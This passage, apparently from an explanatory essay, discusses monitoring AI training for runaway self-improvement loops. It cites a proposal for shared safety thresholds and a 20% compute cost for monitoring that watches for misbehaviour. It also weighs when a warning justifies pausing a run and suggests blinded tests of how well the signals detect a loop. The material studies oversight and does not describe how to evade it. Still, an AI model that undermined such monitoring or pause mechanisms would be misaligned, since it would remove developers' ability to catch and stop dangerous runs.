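A lab that stops alone can also lose ground to competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI has suggested that labs agree on common thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before they proceed, though the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. Monitoring takes compute even if no run is stopped. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a 20% compute overhead for OpenAI's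 expanded monitoring, which watches for misbehaviour and wouldn't by itself detect a runaway.

How strongly to respond to a warning depends on how much work the response would delay or discard. If 15% of warnings are real, as in the invented figures from earlier, stopping is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent in a real runaway is at least 6.5 times the harm done by the stop itself. For a powerful model, a one-day pause to save the state of the loop and play more test games easily meets that threshold, but abandoning a run that took months might not. It therefore seems sensible to let a weak signal automatically trigger a short pause and more tests, and to require stronger evidence for anything longer.

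Developers could start measuring the signals' error rates now. They could check how often each signal gives a false alarm on ordinary loops that are known to have levelled off. To measure the detection rate, researchers could build small loops with feedback of a known strength, for example by giving both sides more training steps whenever their anchored ratings rise. They could record how many rounds each signal takes to respond, without telling the evaluators which loops contain the feedback.
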